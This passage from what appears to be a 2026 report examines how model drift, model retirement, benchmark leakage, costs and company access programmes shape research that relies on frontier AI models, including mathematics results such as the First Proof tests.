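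Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was checking whether the numbers were prime. When Chen and colleagues later included composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent between the two versions.

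Their coding result had a similar weakness. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted that code as broken even when the program inside was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a change in behaviour isn't the same as a loss of ability. But the new formatting still broke software that ran GPT-4's code automatically, and a researcher whose analysis depended on such software would have had the same problem.

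Researchers can detect such changes, if not explain them, by sending the same questions at regular intervals. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of 1,000 fixed questions correctly in March and 74 per cent in June. Treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With p₁ = 0.80, p₂ = 0.74 and n = 1,000, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 percentage points. The drop of 6 points is about three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researcher now knows that something changed between the two dates and that she shouldn't combine data from before and after, but not whether the company changed the weights, the filters or the system prompt.

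Missing information can lead researchers to the wrong explanation even when the model stays the same. One author blamed a model's odd behaviour on training from human feedback, which the model had never had. The author probably described the behaviour correctly but was wrong about its cause. Better documentation would have prevented this mistake and taken almost no effort. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that it was "hugely helpful" when OpenAI published a list matching the models in its papers to the names in its API.

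### What happens when a developer retires a model

In March 2023 OpenAI told users of Codex, its model for writing computer code, that it would shut the model down three days later. Many published experiments had used Codex, and some researchers were in the middle of new ones. After researchers protested, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available through its programme for researchers. The episode showed that a research field had come to depend on a product with no promise of how long it would be available.

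That dependence has since grown. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers from a large archive of language-processing research. Since 2023, nearly half of the papers have used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 95 per cent of those used one of OpenAI's.

By June 2026, 71.6 per cent of the papers that used these companies' models included at least one deprecated version, meaning one that its developer had retired or announced it would retire. 34.3 per cent included a version that no longer ran. The number of papers affected by deprecation nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026.

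These figures overstate the problem a little, because a paper counts as affected even if it used one retired model among several, perhaps only to clean up data. In 1,348 papers, about 7 per cent of those that used closed models, every closed model from the three companies had been retired. On the other hand, the audit couldn't match many mentions to a version, because authors had written only "ChatGPT" or something equally vague. Only 14 per cent of mentions gave an exact version. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* found a similar share in its small sample, where 7 of 40 records identified the model precisely.

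Dong and colleagues also cite a study by Angermeir and colleagues, who examined 85 papers that relied on OpenAI's models and couldn't fully reproduce any of them, partly because some models had been retired. Full reproduction is a demanding standard, though, and some of the results might well reappear in a newer model.

A model's retirement therefore matters more for some papers than for others. If a paper claims that language models struggle with sarcasm, other researchers can test the claim on today's models, so losing the original hardly matters. But if it claims that GPT-4 gave biased advice to tenants in 2024, researchers can confirm it only by testing that version of GPT-4. Claims about what a particular company released are the hardest to check after the model is retired, and journalists, courts and regulators may need to check them years later.

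Developers retire old models because they cost money to run and take up computers that could serve newer ones. The cost rises with the number of models on offer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish deprecation and shutdown dates, so researchers now generally have warning. This helps them finish a project, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to repeat the study after the model is gone.

### Leaked test questions

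Rerunning an old test can also give a misleading result if the model has already seen the questions. Outside researchers have sometimes exposed the questions themselves. Gringras and Salahshoor report that Balloccu and colleagues (2024) examined 255 studies that had tested ChatGPT and estimated that the researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark questions in a single year. OpenAI could train later models on conversations in the ChatGPT app, so questions pasted there might have raised those models' scores.

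Entering test questions into a company's model doesn't prove that the company trained on them. It may have filtered out the questions or never used those conversations, and outsiders can't check. This uncertainty makes progress hard to measure. Suppose GPT-4 got 60 per cent on a set of legal questions in 2023 and its successor got 85 per cent on the same set in 2024. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gain came from training on the questions.

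Keeping some questions secret helps, as long as the researchers test through a service that doesn't train on customers' data. If the successor answers only 70 per cent of the secret questions correctly, memory may account for up to 15 of the 25 points of apparent progress. The researchers can check that the two sets are equally difficult by testing an older model that saw neither. However, other scientists can't inspect the secret questions.

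### Which remedies work?

The easiest remedy is to use a dated version, such as the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, and name it in the paper. The snapshot's weights should stay the same throughout the study. SemiAnalysis, a technology analysis firm, used fixed versions of closed models when it compared them with open ones. Dong and colleagues want every paper to report the exact version, how the researchers accessed the model, whether its developer has scheduled it for retirement, and what others can do once it is gone. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist that also covers settings such as reasoning and tools.

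Such lists are reasonable, but a version number normally identifies only the model, not the safeguards around it. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers in July and again in August 2026, so a biologist who repeated an experiment could get different answers from the same underlying model. Developers could fix this by dating each version of their safeguards too. Where they don't, researchers should record the date of every refusal and every fallback to a weaker model.

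In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so retired models could in principle be run again. But the promise doesn't give outside researchers a way to use those models, and it is a weak guarantee for science because it could end with the company. A more useful policy would be to load retired models for, say, two weeks a year and let researchers submit experiments in advance. This would cost far less than running every model all the time. Bucknall and Trager recommended in 2023 that researchers keep access to older models after newer ones come out, and Dong and colleagues' figures suggest that this mostly hasn't happened.

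The developer of an open-weight model can't alter or withdraw a copy that someone has downloaded, so other researchers can repeat an experiment on the same weights ten years later if they have machines that can run them. Researchers should still record the software and numerical precision they used, since a model compressed to half a byte per weight may answer differently from the original. They should also be careful with hosted copies, because a company that runs an open-weight model for customers can change the model's settings without telling them, as OpenAI can with its own models.

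Open weights don't show how a model came to behave as it does. With a fully open model, researchers can look up whether it was trained with human feedback. If they have enough computing power, they can also retrain it without some of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. Outsiders can repeat both the training and the test only with fully open models, so these models are by far the best basis for claims about causes.

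Anyone can repeat a finding made on a fully open model, but the finding may not apply to Fable 5.2. The lags of three to seven months are for the best open-weight models, and few notable open-weight releases come with their training data. AI2 and the Swiss consortium have much less computing power than the companies at the frontier, so their models may lack behaviours that appear only in the strongest ones. Studying Fable 5.2 directly avoids this problem, but the results may be impossible to repeat by 2028.

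It is probably most sensible to use both open and closed models. A group that studies flattery could look for its cause in a fully open model, where others can check every step, and then send the same 500 prompts to several current closed models. At 20 replies per prompt, this would cost about $280 on Fable 5.2, assuming prompts of 1,000 tokens and replies of 500. The group should publish the prompts, all the raw replies and the code that scored them. After Anthropic retires Fable 5.2, other researchers could still check the scoring for mistakes like the ones in the GPT-4 dispute, and send the prompts to the model's successor.

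## What do scientists in other fields lose when they lack the strongest models?

Scientists who use a model as a tool mostly want the strongest one, and without it they lose the work it would have done for them. That loss is hard to measure in most sciences. It is easiest to measure in mathematics, because experts can give the same problem to several models and can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it.

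### The First Proof tests

In February 2026 a team of 11 mathematicians published ten research questions whose answers they had found but kept private. *First Proof* (2026) was meant to test whether AI could solve such questions without an expert's help. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the best public models solved two in the team's own trials. Everyone else then had a week to try. Outside groups that had several models check one another's work solved one more. OpenAI's internal model seems to have solved five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia agent six, though experts disagree about one of Google's proofs. Together the two companies solved about eight, compared with three for the public.

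Better models don't explain all of that gap, because OpenAI's staff helped. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says the staff set up exchanges between the internal model and ChatGPT to check the proofs, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems. Google said nobody intervened in its run.

The organisers were stricter in June. They ran every test themselves, allowed only public models and no human help, and had at least two experts referee each solution (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three university teams entered harnesses, programs that call a model many times to divide up a problem and check the work. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. A third round followed in October, with ten new problems and much the same rules.

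| Round | System | Main model | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Single prompt | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June | ProofCouncil | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 7 | $3,186 |
| October | Single prompt | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 | About $2,000 |

The October and June scores come from First Proof (2026), which compares the two rounds. Some of the June verdicts were close, and Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports scores of four or five for ChatGPT and six or seven for ProofCouncil.

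ProofCouncil, built mainly at ETH Zurich, solved two more problems than its main model in each round, so a larger budget probably does help, but the improvement is expensive. In October, Astra alone cost about $5 for each problem it solved, while ProofCouncil's two additional problems cost $926 each. More calls to a model don't always help. MerLean, another harness that used Astra, solved only four problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). In June, running the four systems on a geometry problem cost $1,248 in total and produced no substantial progress.

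The choice of model mattered more. Humanize, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K3, spent about as much as ProofCouncil and solved nothing. Reviewers thought Humanize was generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which would put it more than ten months behind on this kind of work. Epoch AI had measured a lag of roughly four months on general tests. This result comes from one harness and one model, and Moonshot released the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a month later. But a mathematician who had only Kimi K3 in October probably couldn't have closed the gap by spending more.

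### Who had access behind the results of 2026?

First Proof's problems are small enough for a mathematician to solve in days or months. In the second half of 2026, AI also settled some famous math problems.

| Date | Result | Who | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Partial result on the Riemann hypothesis | An Anthropic employee | Unreleased Claude |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up" under an outside force | OpenAI | Internal model |
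| October | Results on 372 open problems | OpenAI | Internal model |
| November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Physical Superintelligence, a startup | Non-public Anthropic model |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes blow-up without an outside force | Tristan Buckmaster (New York University) and Levent Alpöge (Anthropic) | Claude and OpenAI's Codex in their earlier work |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Claude |
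| 2 December | One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | DeepMind, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano | Internal Gemini 4 |

Every result in the table involved a model that the public couldn't use or a person who worked for a developer. The startup was the closest to an outsider, and it needed Anthropic's permission to use the model. The Quantum Insider reported the startup's proof, and Radar Digital reported DeepMind's. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) covers the two announcements of 20 November.

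Only the September result, a proof that speeds can become infinite in the equations of fluid flow, clearly needed an enormous budget. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote 130 billion tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, the output alone would cost $5.2 million. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and ten million dollars, while OpenAI's own computing cost may have been nearer one million. A developer can therefore afford experiments that a university would find too expensive even if both had the same model.

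The August result was much cheaper. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points all lie on one line. The model raised the share of these points known to lie on the line from about 42 per cent to more than 66 per cent, but it didn't prove the hypothesis. It wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, which would cost $1,240 at Astra's price. Many researchers could have afforded that, and the employee contributed no mathematics, so outsiders mainly lacked the model. Experts helped afterwards by condensing the argument and looking for gaps.

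*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result in OpenAI's October collection took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The collection covers 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000. OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 6 per cent of those it posed. A mathematician who has spent ten years on one problem needs the model to solve that problem, and can't choose successes from thousands of attempts as a company can.

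OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of these proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much its staff contributed by wording the questions well. Staff support is the hardest of the three advantages to measure because First Proof's later rounds excluded it by design, and most of the other cases combined it with a better model.

Some academics have used private AI systems through personal contacts. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician in Wisconsin, asked Adam Wagner at DeepMind to try a question about permutations on AlphaEvolve, a system that isn't public. The output of an overnight run led Ellenberg and his colleagues in Chile, Mexico and Australia to a structure that one of them said had been in front of their noses for 50 years. Ravi Vakil of Stanford got a proof from another private system, FullProof, whose developer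 was working with his team. Equally good mathematicians who knew nobody at DeepMind couldn't have run either experiment.

### Subscriptions, API charges and grants

Particle physicists have made the most direct case for paying for access. In October 2026 a large group of US theorists responded to the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for AI in science, with *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026). They argue that their field has no substitute for the best models, because each solved problem leads to a new and difficult one. They estimate that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best models, and warn that theorists will be at a disadvantage if institutions restrict them to the open-weight ones.

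The group's complaint about price depends on the kind of access. Most theorists can afford a subscription, although it can be a substantial burden for a doctoral student. Custom-built agents need an API, which can cost much more, and the group wants grants and institutions to pay for it. It also wants theorists to buy access jointly, without committing to one company, because that company's model may not be the best a few months later. Supercomputing centres are a poor fit at present because applicants have to promise particular results, which they can't do for an exploratory session with an agent.

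The blueprint is a request for resources, and it gives no example of a calculation that failed because researchers lacked a frontier model. First Proof's October round makes the blueprint's main claim more believable, at least for problems that resemble research mathematics. The physicists accept that weaker models are good enough for some tasks, and suggest using benchmarks to find out which ones.

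Subscriptions can cost far less than API access for the same use. Gusev and Bernal Neira, at Purdue University, paid $800 a month for two Claude and two ChatGPT subscriptions and ran groups of agents on them. Their first four weeks of use would have cost more than $15,000 at API rates, or nearly 19 times as much. Subscribers can't always expect to save this much, because one of the companies repeatedly reset its usage limits during that period. Researchers whose institutions rule out subscriptions, for example for privacy reasons, have to pay the API price for the same output.

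The agents received a topic or a field and an instruction to make progress, but no scientific ideas. They produced material for 45 potential papers on optimisation and theoretical physical science, including 22 complete drafts. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they expect a full review to take months. So their bottleneck was checking the results, and a larger budget would have given them more to check. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 per cent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the output.

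Laboratory scientists may lose less, because a model can't yet do most of their experiments. In catalysis, the Purdue agents proposed eight experimental programmes but couldn't carry them out, and nobody else has. A chemist without the strongest model loses help with reading, planning and analysis, but her experiments take the same time with or without it. In biology, safeguards can block that help even for researchers who pay for access.

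### How long does the disadvantage last?

Public models have quickly caught up with earlier internal ones. OpenAI's internal model solved about five First Proof problems in February with some help from staff, and the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved about five in June without help. The June problems were probably harder, because public models had solved two of the February problems before the contest, while several newer ones solved none of the June problems in the organisers' preliminary tests.

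The next delay was shorter. On 1 August OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems for less than $2,000 each, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

The price of a given capability is also falling, by a factor of about five to ten each year according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. In October, a single prompt to Astra solved as many problems as ProofCouncil had in June for about a ninetieth of the cost, though the problems were different. Some of Gusev and Bernal Neira's results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been public for almost two months, and they could have used it this way earlier. But the price of the most capable model has risen, so a researcher who always needs the newest one doesn't save much.

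A good mathematician can also make up for a weaker model. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ordinary ChatGPT to work on a question about an optimisation method that had been open for 42 years. The model repeatedly gave him false proofs, and he saved the correct steps and fed them back. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics and hadn't been to university, used ChatGPT to solve a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Nature reports that the strategy surprised specialists.

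We hear about cases like Ryu's and Price's because they worked. The mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that models were having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Still, these two cases show that outsiders could do original work with commercially available models.

Getting access to a model a few months late harms an individual researcher more than it harms science. If a developer's agents prove a conjecture in August, everyone can use the theorem, and an engineer who uses it has little reason to care who proved it. But a doctoral student who planned to prove it in October, when she would have had the same model, needs a new thesis topic.

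### Careers and credit

Gusev and Bernal Neira expect computing budgets to distort how researchers are judged. If two equally able researchers have unequal budgets, the better-funded one will produce more, and a hiring committee will probably credit the researcher rather than the budget. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, has a related worry about grant proposals that set aside large sums to buy tokens from technology companies.

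Junior researchers may do worst. A group with a fixed budget might pay one experienced scientist and spend the rest on computing, because agents can now do many of the small tasks that students used to learn from. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study that found a relative fall of about 16 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to language models. That study covers the wider economy, so it is only indirect evidence about universities. Gusev and Bernal Neira also consider that cheaper results might instead make more questions worth asking and increase the demand for researchers.

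Gusev and Bernal Neira want institutions to stop counting papers and judge results by whether they are correct, new and useful. This would discourage people from publishing whatever their agents write, but researchers with large budgets would keep their advantage, because money also buys correct and useful results. Providing computing as a shared resource, as institutions do with libraries, would address the problem more directly. Gusev and Bernal Neira raise this only as a question to be decided openly, and say they don't have the answer.

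Researchers can get better access by joining a developer. Ryu took leave from his university to work at OpenAI a few months after his proof, and other mathematicians have moved to AI companies. Pay and colleagues may have attracted them as much as the models did. Price took another route by joining the ProofCouncil team, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

Researchers outside the major labs may also find themselves competing with one. Buckmaster and Alpöge had collaborated privately for about a year, using Claude and Codex, when they proved blow-up for two related systems of fluid equations in mid-August. They posted the proofs the day before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts.

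Outsiders can't settle the matter, because only OpenAI can examine what happened to those prompts. Whoever is right, a mathematician who works through a new idea with a frontier model may be sending it to a company that is trying to solve the same problem. She could keep the idea to herself by running an open-weight model on her own machine, but in First Proof's October test the open-weight system solved none of the problems.

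## What do access programmes for academics provide?

OpenAI and Anthropic each run one programme for people who study AI models. OpenAI runs one more, and Anthropic two more, that give scientists free or cheaper use of the models as tools. Researchers who study models get API credits, which pay for requests they send from their own code. Scientists mostly get seats, which are subscriptions in a shared workspace, though Anthropic also gives credits to larger projects. All five programmes lower the price of commercially available models, and none lets outsiders look inside a model or use an unreleased one.

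### Credits for studying models

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits for research on AI's risks and its effects on society. Applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research, and must work in a country where OpenAI offers its API. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company reviews applications four times a year, then takes four to six weeks to issue the credits. A researcher who just misses the March review will probably wait until July or August for credits.

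OpenAI's credits expire after a year, and researchers who move to another university can't take them along. The company especially encourages applications from early-career researchers and people with little funding, many of whom move often.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, $1,000 buys about 36,000 short replies, enough to look for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies to a single prompt. Alternatively, it would pay for about 55 agent runs, if each run uses 2 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens.

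OpenAI's credits don't help much with some of the topics it suggests. These include how models work "mechanistically" and which concepts they use, but researchers need a model's activations to study that, and the API doesn't provide them. The list also includes fine-tuning as a way to align models, but new customers have been unable to fine-tune on OpenAI's platform since May 2026. A researcher could work on an open-weight model instead and spend the credits on having Astra write prompts or grade answers.

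Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program also normally grants $1,000, and only for AI safety and alignment work that the company considers high priority. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the company receives thousands of applications a month, reviews them on the first Monday of each month, and doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants. The programme excludes fine-tuning and unreleased models, which Anthropic reserves for a few partners that test models before release.

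Participants in both programmes must follow the ordinary usage policies, even when testing whether a model can be made to break them. Anthropic may exempt researchers who already work closely with one of its employees, who can ask the company for approval. It directs other jailbreak researchers to its bug bounty.

### Seats and credits for scientists

On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened 10,000 seats for scientists on its Team plan. The head of a laboratory applies and, once approved, can add group members, up to 25 seats in all. Standard seats are free, and Premium seats, which allow five times as much use, cost $15 a month. The University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* estimates that a group of ten on Standard seats saves about $2,400 a year.

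The discount lasts 12 months under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026). The laboratory must register a payment method, and after that period the plan renews at the current price unless cancelled. Anthropic can end the discount early if a group doesn't use Claude for 90 days. Requests that Claude refuses don't count as use, which could matter to biologists. When the plan opened, Anthropic said biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to its weaker Opus models.

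By November the plan also included API credits. Anthropic's help page *Claude Team plan for scientists* lists monthly credits of $20 for each Standard seat and $100 for each Premium seat, up to $500 per group. A laboratory with five Premium seats would pay $75 a month and get $500 in credits. Over a year it would get $6,000 in credits, six times the usual grant for safety research. Computer science is an eligible field, so a university group that studies language models could probably get more credits by applying as scientists than as safety researchers.

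Researchers with larger projects can apply to Anthropic's AI for Science programme for up to $50,000 in credits. The programme began in May 2025 and has supported hundreds of projects, according to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). A mathematician running agents on one hard problem for weeks could use that much credit, but most studies that send prompts to a model and count the answers need far less. The largest science grant is fifty times the usual safety grant, which an academic testing agents on hundreds of long tasks would soon use up.

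### How ChatGPT for Academic Researchers changed

OpenAI announced its programme for scientists on 29 July 2026, promising free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits eligibility to selected degree-granting institutions with a high level of research activity. Each successful applicant could invite four colleagues, who counted towards the 100,000, so the programme would cover 20,000 teams if every team were full.

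OpenAI's original offer gave each academic free access comparable to a ChatGPT Pro account, which costs $200 a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*. A team of five would therefore receive about $12,000 worth of access in a year. Applicants had to have posted a paper on one of three preprint servers within the past three years, according to a letter to staff from the University of Oklahoma (2026). That condition favoured fields in which researchers usually post their papers before peer review. The university also warned staff not to enter protected health information.

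Within twelve days, OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications, for up to 65,000 seats. It put new applicants on a waiting list and held a lottery among the eligible applicants for the first 10,000 seats. If all 13,000 were eligible, between about 15 and 77 per cent would win, depending on how many colleagues they brought. The lower figure assumes that each applicant wanted five seats, and the higher figure assumes that they all applied alone.

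By mid-November, 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined OpenAI's programme. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, the company doubled its target to 200,000 and announced 50,000 new grants, with applications opening on 23 November. Each new grant covers three people instead of five and gives them ChatGPT Plus instead of Pro. Researchers with existing awards keep their original terms.

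EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports that OpenAI explained the change by saying most people in the pilot would have stayed within the Plus limits, so it could reach more teams by giving each one less. That is sensible for a chemist who asks for help with a paper twice a week, but worse for the heaviest users, who also tend to give the model harder work. In OpenAI's July figures, researchers in the top fifth of use in their field were almost twice as likely as others to request tasks that would take a person at least four hours. Mathematicians and physicists who run agents for days are probably among those who lose most from the switch.

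OpenAI also dropped the lottery after feedback from researchers, and now awards grants in the order people apply. Eligible researchers on the waiting list got their instructions before applications opened. For everyone else, the lottery was frustrating but didn't favour people who apply quickly, as the new system does. A lecturer who teaches all morning, or whose university forwards the announcement a week late, now has a worse chance than a colleague whose research office watches for such offers.

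### Comparing the programmes

Google's closest counterpart may be Google Cloud Research Credits. Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, considered including it in *After the Award* (2026), a study of access programmes, but left it out because its public page didn't explicitly mention AI. Some academics can also get Google Cloud credits through Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

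The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, the main public scheme in Lavinda's study, gives researchers and educators in the United States time on computers suitable for AI. Britain's AI Research Resource ran a similar scheme, a cloud pilot with the Hartree Centre, but applications had closed by 19 September 2026.

| Programme | What it grants | Who it is for | How long | Source |
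|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Researchers studying AI's risks and effects | 12 months | OpenAI |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | $1,000 in API credits, rarely more | Researchers studying AI safety and alignment | Not stated | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, November terms | Three Plus seats | Faculty and postdocs in seven fields | Up to 12 months | OpenAI |
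| Claude Team plan for scientists | 1–25 seats and up to $500 a month in API credits | University and non-profit laboratories | 12 months | Anthropic |
| AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Researchers with a scientific project | Not stated | Anthropic |
| NAIRR pilot | Computing time | US researchers and educators | Not stated | Lavinda |

The two seat programmes exclude many academic fields. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics and physics, so historians, economists and linguists can't apply for the free seats. Anthropic's list is similar but includes "related fields".

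Researchers in those fields have a better chance of getting support if they study AI itself. OpenAI's credit programme invites work that draws on philosophy, cognitive science and sociolinguistics. A sociologist could therefore get $1,000 in credits to measure how ChatGPT treats people who write in dialect, but not a free seat to help her analyse interviews about housing.

Computer scientists can get a free chat subscription through OpenAI's programme for academics, but Axios notes that the programme doesn't provide the weights and training data that many researchers who study models want. A chat subscription is poorly suited even to black-box experiments, which don't require weights or training data.

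### From an award to permission to use it

Free access to a model doesn't help a researcher whose university won't let her use it. Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between receiving an award and having permission to do the intended research, and looked for this gap in the public terms of ten programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of them, including Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists. Universities or academic consortia ran three, and the other was the NAIRR pilot.

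Lavinda had expected the ten programmes to have many hidden requirements that only a university could meet, but found three in total. Nine programmes stated clearly who could apply, but six didn't say how long access would last, and seven didn't report any measure of whether people used the access or what came of it. Those seven might still report how many seats they had awarded, which Lavinda didn't count as a measure of use.

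Some of these gaps are in the public pages, not the awards themselves. In September, Lavinda recorded the length of ChatGPT for Academic Researchers as unstated, although the University of Oklahoma had told its staff in August that it was 12 months. A researcher at another university might not have known the length when planning a project.

Language models helped with the coding, in two separate passes over the same documents. The passes agreed completely on which programmes stated a duration. They agreed much less on whether a researcher could start work without further action by her university. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

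κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of programmes on which the passes agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each pass used each label. On this question, p₀ was 0.5 and pₑ was 0.31, so κ was about 0.28. A κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

Lavinda's finding that eight or nine programmes lacked a clear path from award to use is weaker than the finding about duration, on which two passes by language models agreed perfectly. That count includes every programme that a pass labelled "possible" or "unclear". Only one pass identified a definite obstacle, in the Claude plan for scientists, and the other pass labelled that obstacle "possible". The agreement on duration doesn't prove the duration labels right, since both passes could have made the same mistake.

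The study also follows Lavinda's own award, a 25-seat workspace on the Claude plan at a US university whose policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. In a request to the department, Lavinda described supervised work by students using only public or unrestricted data, and asked what approval was needed. An automatic system opened a ticket, but nobody had answered the question eighteen days later or by the time the study came out.

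This is one case, reported by the person who was waiting, and 18 days isn't long for a university to review new software. But it shows how access can be delayed without anyone refusing it, since Anthropic could count the 25 seats as awarded while the university was still reviewing the request.

Anthropic's terms make a long delay costly. The 12 months start when the laboratory signs up, or when the plan launches if that is later, and don't pause while the university decides. A group that doesn't use the plan for 90 days could lose the discount altogether. Anthropic intends the plan for groups whose universities have no Claude agreement, and those universities are probably the least likely to have reviewed Claude already. Academics can start sooner if their university has an existing contract and a legal team that knows the product.

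Universities can fix part of this with little effort. On its page for laboratories that want the free Claude seats, Maryland's engineering school gives an address to write to before applying and warns that work saved in its existing Claude workspace won't be visible in the new one. Lavinda wants universities to name the person who decides, the evidence they need and how long an answer should take. Lavinda also wants companies to report how many awards lead to use, how long that takes, and whether the work is continuing at a fixed point, such as 90 days later.

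The University of Toronto's award of Claude credits was the only programme in which neither pass found an obstacle between award and use. It also stated a duration and asked for or reported some measure of use or results. A university that hands out credits itself can settle the rules before researchers apply. This may be why Toronto's terms were clearer, but one programme isn't enough to establish that.

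### Can company-supported research be independent?

OpenAI and Anthropic choose whom to support and don't have to justify their choices. Anthropic decides eligibility for its science plan "in its sole discretion", and OpenAI checks whether proposals for API credits fit the programme's priorities.

This can distort what we know about a model even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a company receives 100 good proposals, 50 of which are likely to find a serious fault in its model. It supports 10 of those and 40 of the others. If the studies turn out as expected, 80 per cent of the resulting papers will be reassuring. The published terms contain no evidence that either company selects proposals this way. OpenAI's topics include misuse and fairness, where findings could reflect badly on its models, but outsiders can't see which proposals it rejected.

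A grant of $1,000 gives a company only modest influence, because a researcher who is turned down can still pay for the same model, though she may struggle to raise the money. A company has much more influence over access that isn't for sale. The clearest example is the exemption Anthropic grants from its usage policy. A red teamer who needs one must have a close collaborator at the company whose model she hopes to break, and she may hesitate to embarrass a colleague she will need again. OpenAI had similar power over the safety researchers it invited to test unreleased models in 2024. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed it to review their prompts and withdraw their access.

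The company also gains information, and perhaps customers, by offering free seats. Outlook Business describes OpenAI's programme as part of a strategy to embed its technology in scientific research. A laboratory that spends a year building its methods around ChatGPT or Claude will find it harder to stop using it when the free period ends, or to tell a grant committee that another model would be adequate.

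OpenAI doesn't train its models on the programme's data by default, but it may study how participants use ChatGPT. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 participants. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and 98 per cent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All three authors worked for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor.

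The result about reading and writing is fairly believable, partly because it is less exciting than the discoveries OpenAI advertises. The 98 per cent figure is poor evidence about scientists in general, since the participants had applied for free ChatGPT. They also estimated that their work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, but OpenAI had no comparison group. To do better, an independent team would need both the messages and a group of similar scientists without access. The lottery would have been a good opportunity for this because it chose winners by chance, which a first-come, first-served system doesn't do.

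An intermediary can reduce the company's influence over who gets support. Toronto and Stanford run their own credit awards, and in October Anthropic announced partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups. OpenAI has given $5 million to a Simons Foundation initiative that helps mathematicians examine results produced by AI. If the foundation or university picks the projects, the company can't quietly turn down a proposal it finds awkward. The company still decides which models the credits cover and when to suspend an account.

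### What public computing changes

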